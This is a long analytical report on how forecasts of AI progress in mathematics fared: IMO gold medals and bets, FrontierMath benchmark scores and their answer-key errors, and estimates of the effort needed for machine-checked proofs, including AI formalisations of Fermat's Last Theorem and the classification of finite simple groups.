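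Both companies' models read the official problems and wrote proofs in English, without using Lean, within the contestants' time limits. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei stressed that the result did not come from a narrow method designed for the task.

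AlphaProof could only prove formal statements, but its proofs were guaranteed to be correct. A general language model can discuss any subject but has no external check on its proofs. It has to produce a long chain of reasoning, detect its own errors and stop at the right point. Wei compared tests by how long the best human solvers need per problem: about one minute for MATH, ten minutes for a harder American contest and 100 minutes for the IMO. A model trained mostly on short-answer questions had to keep its reasoning sound for much longer on IMO problems, and a program could not easily mark the resulting proofs.

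OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to grade its solutions, while Google submitted its solutions to the IMO's graders. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and called its solutions clear and precise (quoted in Thaman, Xu and Ad Astra, 2025, *gdm claims gold medal*). He also said that the IMO could not validate the methods behind the AI results, according to the Australian newsletter The Sizzle.

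Official marking matters most when a proof is messy. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that graders can quickly mark a clean proof along expected lines, but need an agreed standard for how many points to deduct for a gap. It also says that OpenAI's proofs were in a strange style. A month before the results, Myers (2025) had argued that the people who marked the contestants' work on a problem should also mark the AI's, and that the AI should choose which of its attempts to submit.

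Before the contest, Christiano had settled most of these points for the bet. He wrote that he would accept proofs in Lean or ordinary language, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. Its developers had to finalize the software, settings and computers beforehand, and could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best.

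The deadline was ambiguous because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano would have raised his forecast from 8% to about 10% if developers could try the 2025 problems until December. The July results made the difference irrelevant. The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and resolved yes once Christiano confirmed.

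Yudkowsky earned his one bit of credit, although he too had thought gold unlikely. Christiano was wrong about both the probability and how AI would win gold. He had mainly feared that a traditional prover would win in an easy year when four solutions were enough, but general language models won in a year that required five. His 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up, since no AI solved problem 6 in 2025.

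### How much the gold revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of new ability because of that year's problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. On his scale, 5 is easy for an IMO problem, 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
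| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with much more algebra than people need |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct final answer |

Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. The result therefore places the models' limit somewhere between 25 and 50, and AI could already solve some problems in that range. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google had reported in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30.

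Public models were close behind. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries, where each try was the best of 32 drafts. A UCLA professor reported getting all five solutions from the same model, without further training, by using a program to organise its work.

Epoch AI also looked for new kinds of reasoning in the proofs and found none. In problem 1, for example, a set of lines has to cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. Chen's solution explains this step in one sentence, while the models used paragraphs of algebra.

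The argument is right about the upper limit of the models' ability, but it undervalues reliability, which Epoch AI did accept as a real achievement. Suppose a model solves each of five problems with a probability of 70%, independently. The chance that it solves all five is

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%.$$

A system that has a 95% chance of solving each problem independently has a 77% chance of solving all five. Going from occasional success to five complete proofs with one submission each can therefore be a large advance, even if no problem is harder than before. This reliability also matters in research, where one wrong step can invalidate a long proof.

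Epoch AI's own forecasts show that the result was more surprising than the later argument suggests. It had expected a language model to solve three problems, and the models solved five. It had given a 5% chance to an event that included a language model solving problem 3 or 6, and two models solved problem 3. Epoch AI could fairly reply that this problem 3 was unusually easy, and that the forecast was meant to describe hard problems. But everyone who forecast a gold medal could make the same excuse, since they all knew that the exam's difficulty varies.

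In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's IMO (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In July, several systems achieved a perfect score of 42. These scores suggest that the 2025 result was more than a lucky draw of easy problems. They don't prove that AI systems already had this ability in 2025, because developers had another year to improve their models.

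### The perfect scores of July 2026

The Chinese company RedNote announced that its dots-note-3.0 model had solved all six problems at the 2026 contest in Shanghai. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was still in testing and was the lightest of three in its family. Huawei reported a perfect score for its Celia system in the same week.

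InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to return solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules strictly forbade human help and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

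The investor Deedy Das separately gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. The test was unofficial, so it would not settle a question that required marking by the IMO, but it suggests that the ability was already widespread.

### One medal, several resolutions

The July 2025 results settled some forecasts and left others open, although all of them were about an AI winning gold at the IMO.

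| Question | Terms that decided it | Settled by the 2025 golds? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | Any format, contestants' time limit, closed systems allowed | Yes |
| Grand Challenge | Lean proofs, open-source release before the contest | No |
| AIMO grand prize | Open-source model, approved competition | No |
| Metaculus, public model | The public must have access to the model | No |
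| Metaculus, open-source AI | The model must be open source | No |

The two Metaculus estimates moved later after AI won gold. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) shows the estimate for a publicly available model moving from 10 January to 7 July 2026, and the one for an open-source model from 21 June to 15 August 2026. The winning models were experimental and did not qualify, and the next contest was a year away. Someone who saw only these dates might conclude that progress had slowed.

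In the summer of 2025, the Manifold page for *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score* listed a related question, trading at 9%, on whether a model published before the 2025 contest would achieve gold-medal performance. The UCLA professor's result came from such a model, but it counts only if the question allows a program around the model written after the problems were public.

Some Lean users wanted to relax the Grand Challenge's rules after the fact. One argued that the rules existed only to make results verifiable and reproducible, and that the IMO's graders had verified Google's proofs. Kunvar Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. Buzzard said the challenge had "absolutely" been meant to require theorem provers and open-source methods, because he wanted to promote both.

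The company Harmonic also solved the first five problems in 2025, with machine-checkable proofs, but the Grand Challenge required the system to be open source as well. RedNote's model, which got a perfect score in 2026, would have failed the same requirement because the company promised to release it only after the contest.

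## Forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark, 2024 to 2026

Whether a forecast came true is less open to dispute for FrontierMath than for the IMO, because a program marks every answer. But a model's score depends partly on who runs the test and which version of the problems they use, and both changed between 2024 and 2026.

### Expectations at the launch

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had looked at some of the problems, told Epoch AI that he expected them to remain hard for AI for at least several years.

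Traders on Manifold were about as cautious. In the market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, they bet on the year in which a model would first reach that score with one attempt at each problem. In mid-December 2024, the probabilities were 5% for 2025, 15% for 2026, 22% for 2027 and 27% for 2028, which put the median in 2028.

On 13 December 2024, Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts for five benchmarks at the end of 2025. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly all of them, with the exception of FrontierMath. About a week after the forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath.

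### What the 24% measured

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that people had read too much into o3's score. It reports that Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, was shocked by the score and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". By then the public could use a smaller model, o3-mini, which solved 20% of the problems with eight tries at each and 32% with a tool for running Python programs, but was far from winning an IMO gold medal.

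A commenter from Epoch AI pointed out under the same post that OpenAI had published two scores for each model, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. The commenter didn't know what produced the higher scores, but suggested some mixture of extra computing power, tools and majority voting. The highest score Epoch AI measured for the full o3 was 18.7%.

| Date | Best score | Problems | Who measured it |
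|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | Original set | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | 24% | Original set | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | 19% | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | 29% | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | 94% | Tiers 1–3, version 2 | Reported by Todd |

The record score seems to drop in early 2025 only because the table switches from OpenAI's measurements to Epoch AI's. The problems also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a set of 180 problems from November 2024 and a set of 290 from February 2025.

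The Manifold traders raised their forecasts sharply after o3. By April 2025 they put the chance that a model would first pass 80% on the benchmark at 26% for 2025 and 48% for 2026. A model first passed 80% in 2026, at least on the corrected problems, so the traders' log score improved from 2.7 bits to 1.1. They were right to react to o3, though they put too much probability on 2025.

### The survey for the end of 2025

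From late 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It attracted 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter, and 353 of them answered the FrontierMath question. Their median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

This is the most accurate forecast in the record so far. The respondents were unusual in that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but that half was no more accurate on the survey's benchmark questions than those who expected it later. The 22 forecasters on a Metaculus question about the same event, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, also came close, with an estimate of 42.4%.

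Some of the survey's accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before o3's announcement was around 30% below the result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. If those percentages are relative to the result, the two medians were about 28% and 45%. The forecasters also had to predict a score measured by Epoch AI from a starting score measured by OpenAI, whose scores are often higher than Epoch AI's.

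Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges did contain it. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because all the ranges were for the same result, and many would have missed it if the best model had scored 60%.

Epoch AI's reviewer was less accurate than the median respondent. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and he still thought afterwards that 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level problems might score around 75%. He said he was wrong partly because the tiers were a poor guide to which problems are difficult for AI, since a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving anything. He also said he had read too much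 into o3's jump.

### What the expert panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about FrontierMath in its first round, in the summer of 2025. The question covered only Tiers 1 to 3. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that November.

| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | Share expecting at least 90% by 2030 |
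|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 31% | 55% | 75% | 23% |
| Public (median) | 27% | 38% | 50% | 6% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The 23% in the last column is the share of experts whose median forecast was 90% or more, not the probability that experts gave to saturation. The public's figure in that column comes from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute.

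All the medians for the end of 2025 were too low, even though LEAP's panellists answered at least half a year later than the first respondents to the AI Digest survey. The most likely reason is the starting score. LEAP told its panellists that the record was 19%, Epoch AI's measurement from April, while most people in the earlier survey started from OpenAI's 24%. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score of at least 41.3%. The typical member of the public gave the same chance of at least 35%, a score the best model had clearly passed by December.

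The longer-range forecasts did worse. AI had passed the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 by September 2026, when it scored 94%. This took at most about 14 months from the date of the forecast, which had allowed about 65 months. The horizon ratio is therefore at most 0.2.

Some panellists with high forecasts compared FrontierMath with MATH, on which scores had risen from 7% to 90% in three years, and expected FrontierMath scores of 70% to 80% or more by 2028. Others pointed out that models that reason at length were new and that answers a program can check make good training material. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they copy patterns in language and that advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity. Others with low forecasts thought that there was too little good mathematical text to train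 on, or that AI companies had no commercial reason to care.

Optimists and pessimists both cited the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores often follow, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. One optimist wrote that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%, while some pessimists thought the fastest progress was already over. The optimist has the better argument if the curve is an ordinary one that ends at 100%, because its steepest part is at 50% and the record then stood at 19%, so the pessimists needed a reason to expect the curve to level off much lower.

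Todd, who was on the panel, says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but he probably meant 1 January 2026 for the first forecast. LEAP's deadlines were 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so none fell at the end of 2026. Todd also describes himself as more bullish than most panellists. That fits a forecast of 32% for the end of 2025, for which the experts' median forecast was 31%, but not for the end of 2026. He missed by about 9 points if he meant 1 January 2026, and by about 60 if he meant the end of that year.

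### Errors in the answer key

The scores of 40.7% and 94% come from different versions of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in those tiers, or 43% of the original 300. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

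If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. With a third of the stored answers wrong, a perfect model would score about 67%, unless it repeated the problem writers' mistakes.

No forecaster in 2025 seems to have expected such a low ceiling. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, one listed reason for a lower forecast was an error rate of "probably 10%".

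Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes an October 2025 experiment in which GPT-5 attempted the whole benchmark 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in the first run and 46% in at least one of the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, with the gain falling from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems another hundred times each, and it solved none of them.

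AI models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once in all recorded runs. Epoch AI guessed that unlimited repeated runs would raise this to at most 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for the entire 30% that models seemed unable to solve, since models would fail repeatedly on a problem with a wrong stored answer just as they would on one that was too hard.

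The same correction reduces the error in the forecast by Epoch AI's reviewer. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, a score of 40.7% on all problems is about 61% on the valid ones, so his forecast of 75% was too high by 14 points instead of 34. The survey's median is harder to reassess. Respondents who extrapolated from earlier scores were using figures with the same errors, so their forecast of the reported score was still a good one. Those who had judged the difficulty of the problems themselves were predicting something closer to the 61% score on valid problems.

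The errors also complicate the official resolution of LEAP's question. Under its rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the organisers will have models tested on the original set from April 2025, or consult experts if that is impossible. On the original set, even a model that solved every valid problem might never reach the experts' median forecast of 75%, let alone 90%. The 23% of experts who expected saturation by 2030 could therefore be judged wrong, even though their prediction came true four years early.

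### Extrapolating in log-odds

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended past scores in a straight line to September 2026. The record rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025, or almost 3 percentage points a month. Nine more months at that rate would give 67%. The same line reaches an impossible 112% by the end of 2027.

Log-odds avoid this problem. For a score $p$ between 0 and 1, they are

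$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. The log-odds go to minus infinity as the score approaches 0% and to plus infinity as it approaches 100%, so a straight line in $L$ can continue forever while $p$ follows an S-curve and stays between 0% and 100%. An S-curve is also plausible if models improve steadily and most problems are of middling difficulty, because a given improvement then lets models solve many more problems when the score is near 50% and few more when it is near 0% or 100%.

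Todd says his early forecasts suffered because he didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The two steps are similar in log-odds, with increases of 0.71 and 0.81. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point increase, adds only 0.20.

For the two FrontierMath scores,

$$L_{\text{Nov 2024}} = \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} = -3.89, \qquad L_{\text{Dec 2025}} = \ln\frac{0.407}{0.593} = -0.38.$$

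$L$ rose by 3.52 in 13 months, or 0.27 a month. Nine more months at that rate would add 2.43 and bring $L$ to 2.06, or a score of 89%. This is close to the 94% that followed, but extrapolating from other starting points gives very different results.

| Starting score | Log-odds forecast for September 2026 | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, November 2024 | 89% | 67% |
| 24%, December 2024 (OpenAI's figure) | 55% | 53% |
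| 19%, April 2025 (Epoch AI's figure) | 70% | 65% |

Every line in the table passes through 40.7% in December 2025, so its slope depends only on the starting score. Moving the start by one month, from just before o3 to just after, cuts the monthly gain in log-odds from 0.27 to 0.065. Starting before o3 includes its jump in the trend, which implies that more jumps will come. Forecasters therefore had to judge whether o3 was a one-off, because three or four scores were too few to settle that with a formula.

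The success of the first line was also partly luck. Someone who had used the same method in April 2025, with scores of 2% in November 2024 and 19% in April, would have forecast 92% for December 2025, more than double what the best model scored.

Correcting for the errors raises all the log-odds forecasts. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right, the scores on the valid ones were about 3% in November 2024, 36% in December 2024 and 61% in December 2025. Extending the trend from November 2024 then gives 96% for September 2026, and extending the trend from December 2024 gives 77%. The actual score is between these forecasts but much closer to 96%, so progress in 2026 was faster than the trend after o3 even after correcting for the errors.

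Cotra used another kind of extrapolation and came much closer than LEAP's medians. In January 2026 she forecast the end-of-year value of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and worked out that it corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1 to 3. She lowered this to perhaps 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. AI had passed that score by September.

### Tier 4

Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%.

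In May 2026, traders on the Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the median year-end score between 60% and 70%, and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. By September, OpenAI had announced a score of 98% for *GPT-6 Astra*. If the market resolves on that figure, the May forecast's log score will be 4.6 bits, worse than that of the Manifold traders' forecast from before o3, even though the May forecast had only a few months to run. The market's rules allowed for an updated set of problems, and in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Traders who had treated the published scores as a fair measure of ability therefore started from too low a figure.

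### OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch AI held back. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it could see, its scores would overstate how well its models solve new problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, with 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. The second group has only 53 problems, so a 10-point gap can easily arise by chance. On Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds 20 problems as well as their solutions, and the model scored higher on these (55%) than on the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25%).

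The Tier 4 comparison is the stronger evidence against cheating, though it involves fewer problems. OpenAI had the text of every problem in Tiers 1 to 3 and could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Google had no such access, yet its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think held the record in August 2025 with 29%.

Even if access explained the whole gap on Tiers 1 to 3, the timing would change only a little. The difference between 50% and 42% is 0.32 in log-odds, which is just over one month of progress at the faster rate above and five months at the slower one.

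OpenAI's access to the benchmark may have affected the forecasts more than the scores. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Forecasters in November 2024 therefore could not know that OpenAI had commissioned 300 hard mathematics problems, a sign that it expected its models to start solving them.

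## Estimates of the labour of machine-checked proof, 1994 to 2026

People who write formal proofs have long estimated how much work it takes to put known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Until recently they did nearly all of this work by hand, so their estimates were mainly of human labour, unlike forecasts of FrontierMath scores, which predicted what AI would be able to do.

### The QED Manifesto

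In 1994 *The QED Manifesto*, an anonymous pamphlet, proposed a computer system that would represent "all important mathematical knowledge and techniques" and check every proof. That May, about thirty researchers met at Argonne National Laboratory to consider whether such an encyclopedia was desirable and feasible (Pieper, *The QED Workshop*, 1994). The project seems to have died out around 1996 (nLab, *The QED Project*).

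In 2007 Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist who keeps track of formal proofs, wrote that the future described in the QED manifesto had not happened. One reason was social, and Buzzard (2020), in *QED manifesto revisited*, quotes Wiedijk's observation that nobody had worked out how to keep a library well organised while opening it to many contributors. Organisation matters because a formal proof can build on another only if the two use compatible definitions.

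Freek Wiedijk's rule of thumb was that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week to formalise. He warned that no individual or small research group could come close to the QED Manifesto's goal alone.

### Why a page takes a week

Part of the work is filling in the steps that ordinary proofs skip. If a textbook proves a claim for $a < b$ and adds that the other case is similar, a formaliser has to show exactly how the argument carries over. Formalisers also can't cite most published mathematics, because only a small part of it has been formalised.

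How much is missing depends on the subject. Before his project on Fermat's Last Theorem began, Buzzard pointed out in *On the ingredients for Fermat* that people could formalise some new results in combinatorics as soon as they appeared. Many of the central objects in the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, did not yet have formal definitions.

Definitions can take longer to formalise than proofs. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) writes that the natural numbers take a couple of lines to define, while the definition of Riemannian manifolds, the curved spaces of geometry, took many months of thought, experiment and review. A poor definition creates a lot of extra work because every later theorem depends on it. For many years, formalisers therefore chose famous theorems with long proofs about simple objects, such as maps, spheres and finite groups.

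### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it in 1998 with long computer calculations, but the referees could not check everything, and the full proof took nearly eight years to appear. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he estimated would take about 20 work-years.

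Hales and his collaborators finished on 10 August 2014, more than eleven and a half years after the announcement (Hales et al., 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*). This doesn't mean they beat the estimate, which was in work-years, each equal to one person's full-time labour for a year. Few people were working on the project for much of that time. Hales et al. write that major work on the text of the proof began only in 2008, when funding arrived, and that a conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned the project into a large international collaboration.

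They also list five doctoral theses directly related to Flyspeck. If each represents three years of work on the project, that is 15 work-years before counting Hales and everyone else. The total was therefore probably above 20 work-years, but the estimate seems to have been about the right size. Hales could estimate the labour because he knew the proof and roughly how fast people could formalise it, but the finishing date depended on when helpers and money would arrive, which he could not know.

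### Szegedy's dates

In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026.

In a 2020 paper, he based his argument on autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language. A program that could translate textbooks and papers would give a theorem prover a huge supply of problems to practise on, and the proof checker would show which attempts had succeeded. A better prover could then fill more of the gaps in the translations, so the translator and the prover would improve together. Szegedy was still arguing for this approach in 2025, when TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* introduced him as chief scientist of Morph Labs.

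As late as July 2026, Fortune (2026) described Szegedy's "supermathematician" as something language models might eventually become. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Szegedy's forecast had no agreed test, but on most reasonable readings its horizon ratio is about 0.7 for the original date and close to 1 for the revised one. His forecast did much better than the surveys of AI researchers.

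Szegedy was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected translation to produce strong mathematical reasoning, but general language models became good at both tasks without a large collection of texts matched with their formal versions.

### Buzzard's plan for Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2023, Kevin Buzzard applied for funding to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A full proof is about 2,000 to 3,000 pages long, while earlier formalisation projects had covered at most a few hundred. Buzzard therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. That roughly means formalising the 150 or so pages of papers by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor that completed the proof, but not the work they cite.

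Wiedijk's rule shows why he drew the line there. With 45 working weeks in a year, the two targets come to

$$\frac{150}{45} \approx 3 \text{ work-years} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2{,}000 \text{ to } 3{,}000}{45} \approx 44 \text{ to } 67 \text{ work-years}.$$

Research papers are denser than textbooks, so the true figures would be higher. The British funding body EPSRC gave Buzzard £1 million to cover October 2024 to September 2029. When he won the grant, he said he didn't know whether the whole proof could be finished in that time, but he was confident about the reduction.

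The plan was based on people doing the work. In 2023 language models had been trained on billions of lines of Python but only millions of lines of Lean, and autoformalisation looked difficult. By the time Buzzard gave a talk in Exeter on 8 April 2026, AI systems had begun to formalise proofs. Math Inc. had formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, apparently in a week. A group at Meta had used 13,000 agents to formalise a 700-page textbook in a week, for $100,000.

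In the talk, Buzzard suggested that he might spend the grant on a cruise, come back in 2028 and have the available tools formalise the entire proof in a week, but he said he didn't believe it. He explained that the companies had chosen their targets carefully, and that every definition they needed was either already in Mathlib or easy to write. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed several elaborate definitions that Mathlib lacked. When he asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own proof required, its first answer was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right. By then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself.

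He challenged believers in autoformalisation to formalise a theorem that Barry Mazur had proved in a 150-page paper in 1977. Every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on that theorem. He was still confident that the reduction would be finished by 2029, but wrote that he "cannot really see a path towards formalizing all of it by 2029". He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year.

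### Eleven days in August

Four months later, on 7 August, a small team at Anthropic started a run that formalised all of it by the evening of 17 August. Tianyi Peng, whose group at Columbia University builds formalisation tools, directed dozens of agents running on a general-purpose internal model. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

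Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia's DAPLab that organises a project as a unified tree of statements (DAPLab, 2026). Each entry contains one theorem, which an agent can prove by assuming the statements directly below it while other agents work on those. For example, if theorem A follows from B and C, three agents can work on the three proofs at once, and none has to remember the whole argument. Descriptions in ordinary language let agents search for results that others have already proved.

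A proof of statement A that relies on statement B is useless if B is false, because nobody can prove B. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, and another found a counterexample by computing that case.

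Checking each proof separately can also miss circular reasoning. If A's proof assumed B and B's proof assumed A, both would pass although neither theorem had been established. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project. An independent kernel accepted the result, and a comparison tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. Buzzard compiled the code and ran the comparison himself.

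The agents used Mathlib, followed the opening steps of Buzzard's plan, and adapted 106 files from his project and an earlier one on Fermat.

### The plan and the result

Buzzard wrote on Xena that the proof went much further than what he had promised to formalise but did not replace his project. He had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people could explore a modern proof, whereas Anthropic's agents had followed an older one. He had already been 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was correctly proved, so he thought people could learn a great deal about autoformalisation from the result but almost nothing new about mathematics. He compared his £1 million and five years with Anthropic's 11 days and wondered whether the company had spent more money.

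The code is also hard to reuse. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and updating to a newer version of Lean required changes to 26% of the proof files. Mazur's theorem and the other major results appear only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so Buzzard's challenge was arguably only half met.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue that such code probably has little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof is worth having only if mathematicians can use it to do more mathematics. They cite the sphere-packing project, whose original team found it easier to discard Math Inc.'s code than to clean it up. So faster proof-writing has not solved Wiedijk's problem of the well-organised library.

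### The classification of finite simple groups

The argument that the mathematics was never in doubt is weaker for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. On 26 October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete formal version. The company's engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

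The agents began with a blueprint of the proof. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), they worked through 108 milestones, divided into about 380 smaller tasks, and Lean's kernel checked every step. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for one group. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the proof with a new theorem.

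At a week per page, formalizing 15,000 pages would take about 330 work-years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Even if all 31 worked on each of the run's 24 days, that would be only a little over three work-years, not counting any preparation before the run.

A team led from Tsinghua University had been formalising parts of the same proof with AI since January. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team had finished four major theorems in about seven months. One of them, the odd order theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalise by hand. Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, said that a full formal proof of the classification was still very far off. The article appeared on 3 September, less than eight weeks before Axiom's announcement.

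| Project | Pages of mathematics | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, combinatorics textbook | 700 | 1 week | 130,000 |
| Tsinghua, four theorems on finite groups | 1,037 | About 7 months | 994,000 |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | 2,000–3,000 | 11 days | 13 million |
| Axiom, finite simple groups | About 15,000 | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The line counts exaggerate the differences because machine-written code is repetitive, and the page counts are rough.

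### Whether the people doing the work forecast it better

Buzzard's five-year timetable should not count as a failed forecast. It described what he and his collaborators could do by hand, and in April 2026 he still expected to meet it. Anthropic's result relied on automation that the timetable did not try to predict, so the timetable should not be judged against it.

His remark in April is different because he had considered what AI might do. If he expected the full proof no earlier than 2029, the horizon ratio is at most 0.13, about as low as for the AI researchers' 2023 forecast of publishable theorems. He was right that the missing definitions were an obstacle, but the agents wrote the ones they needed. The calculation behind his joke, using Meta's rate of 700 pages a week, gives three to four weeks for the full proof, which is much closer to the actual time of less than two weeks.

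Outsiders made few forecasts comparable to his. Manifold has a question on whether an AI will be able to formalise at least 75% of the mathematical proofs that appear as preprints in 2029, but that task is broader and the question is still open. Szegedy and the optimists Buzzard mentioned were right, and most of them built AI systems. They also had a commercial interest in optimism, and people remember their predictions partly because they came true.

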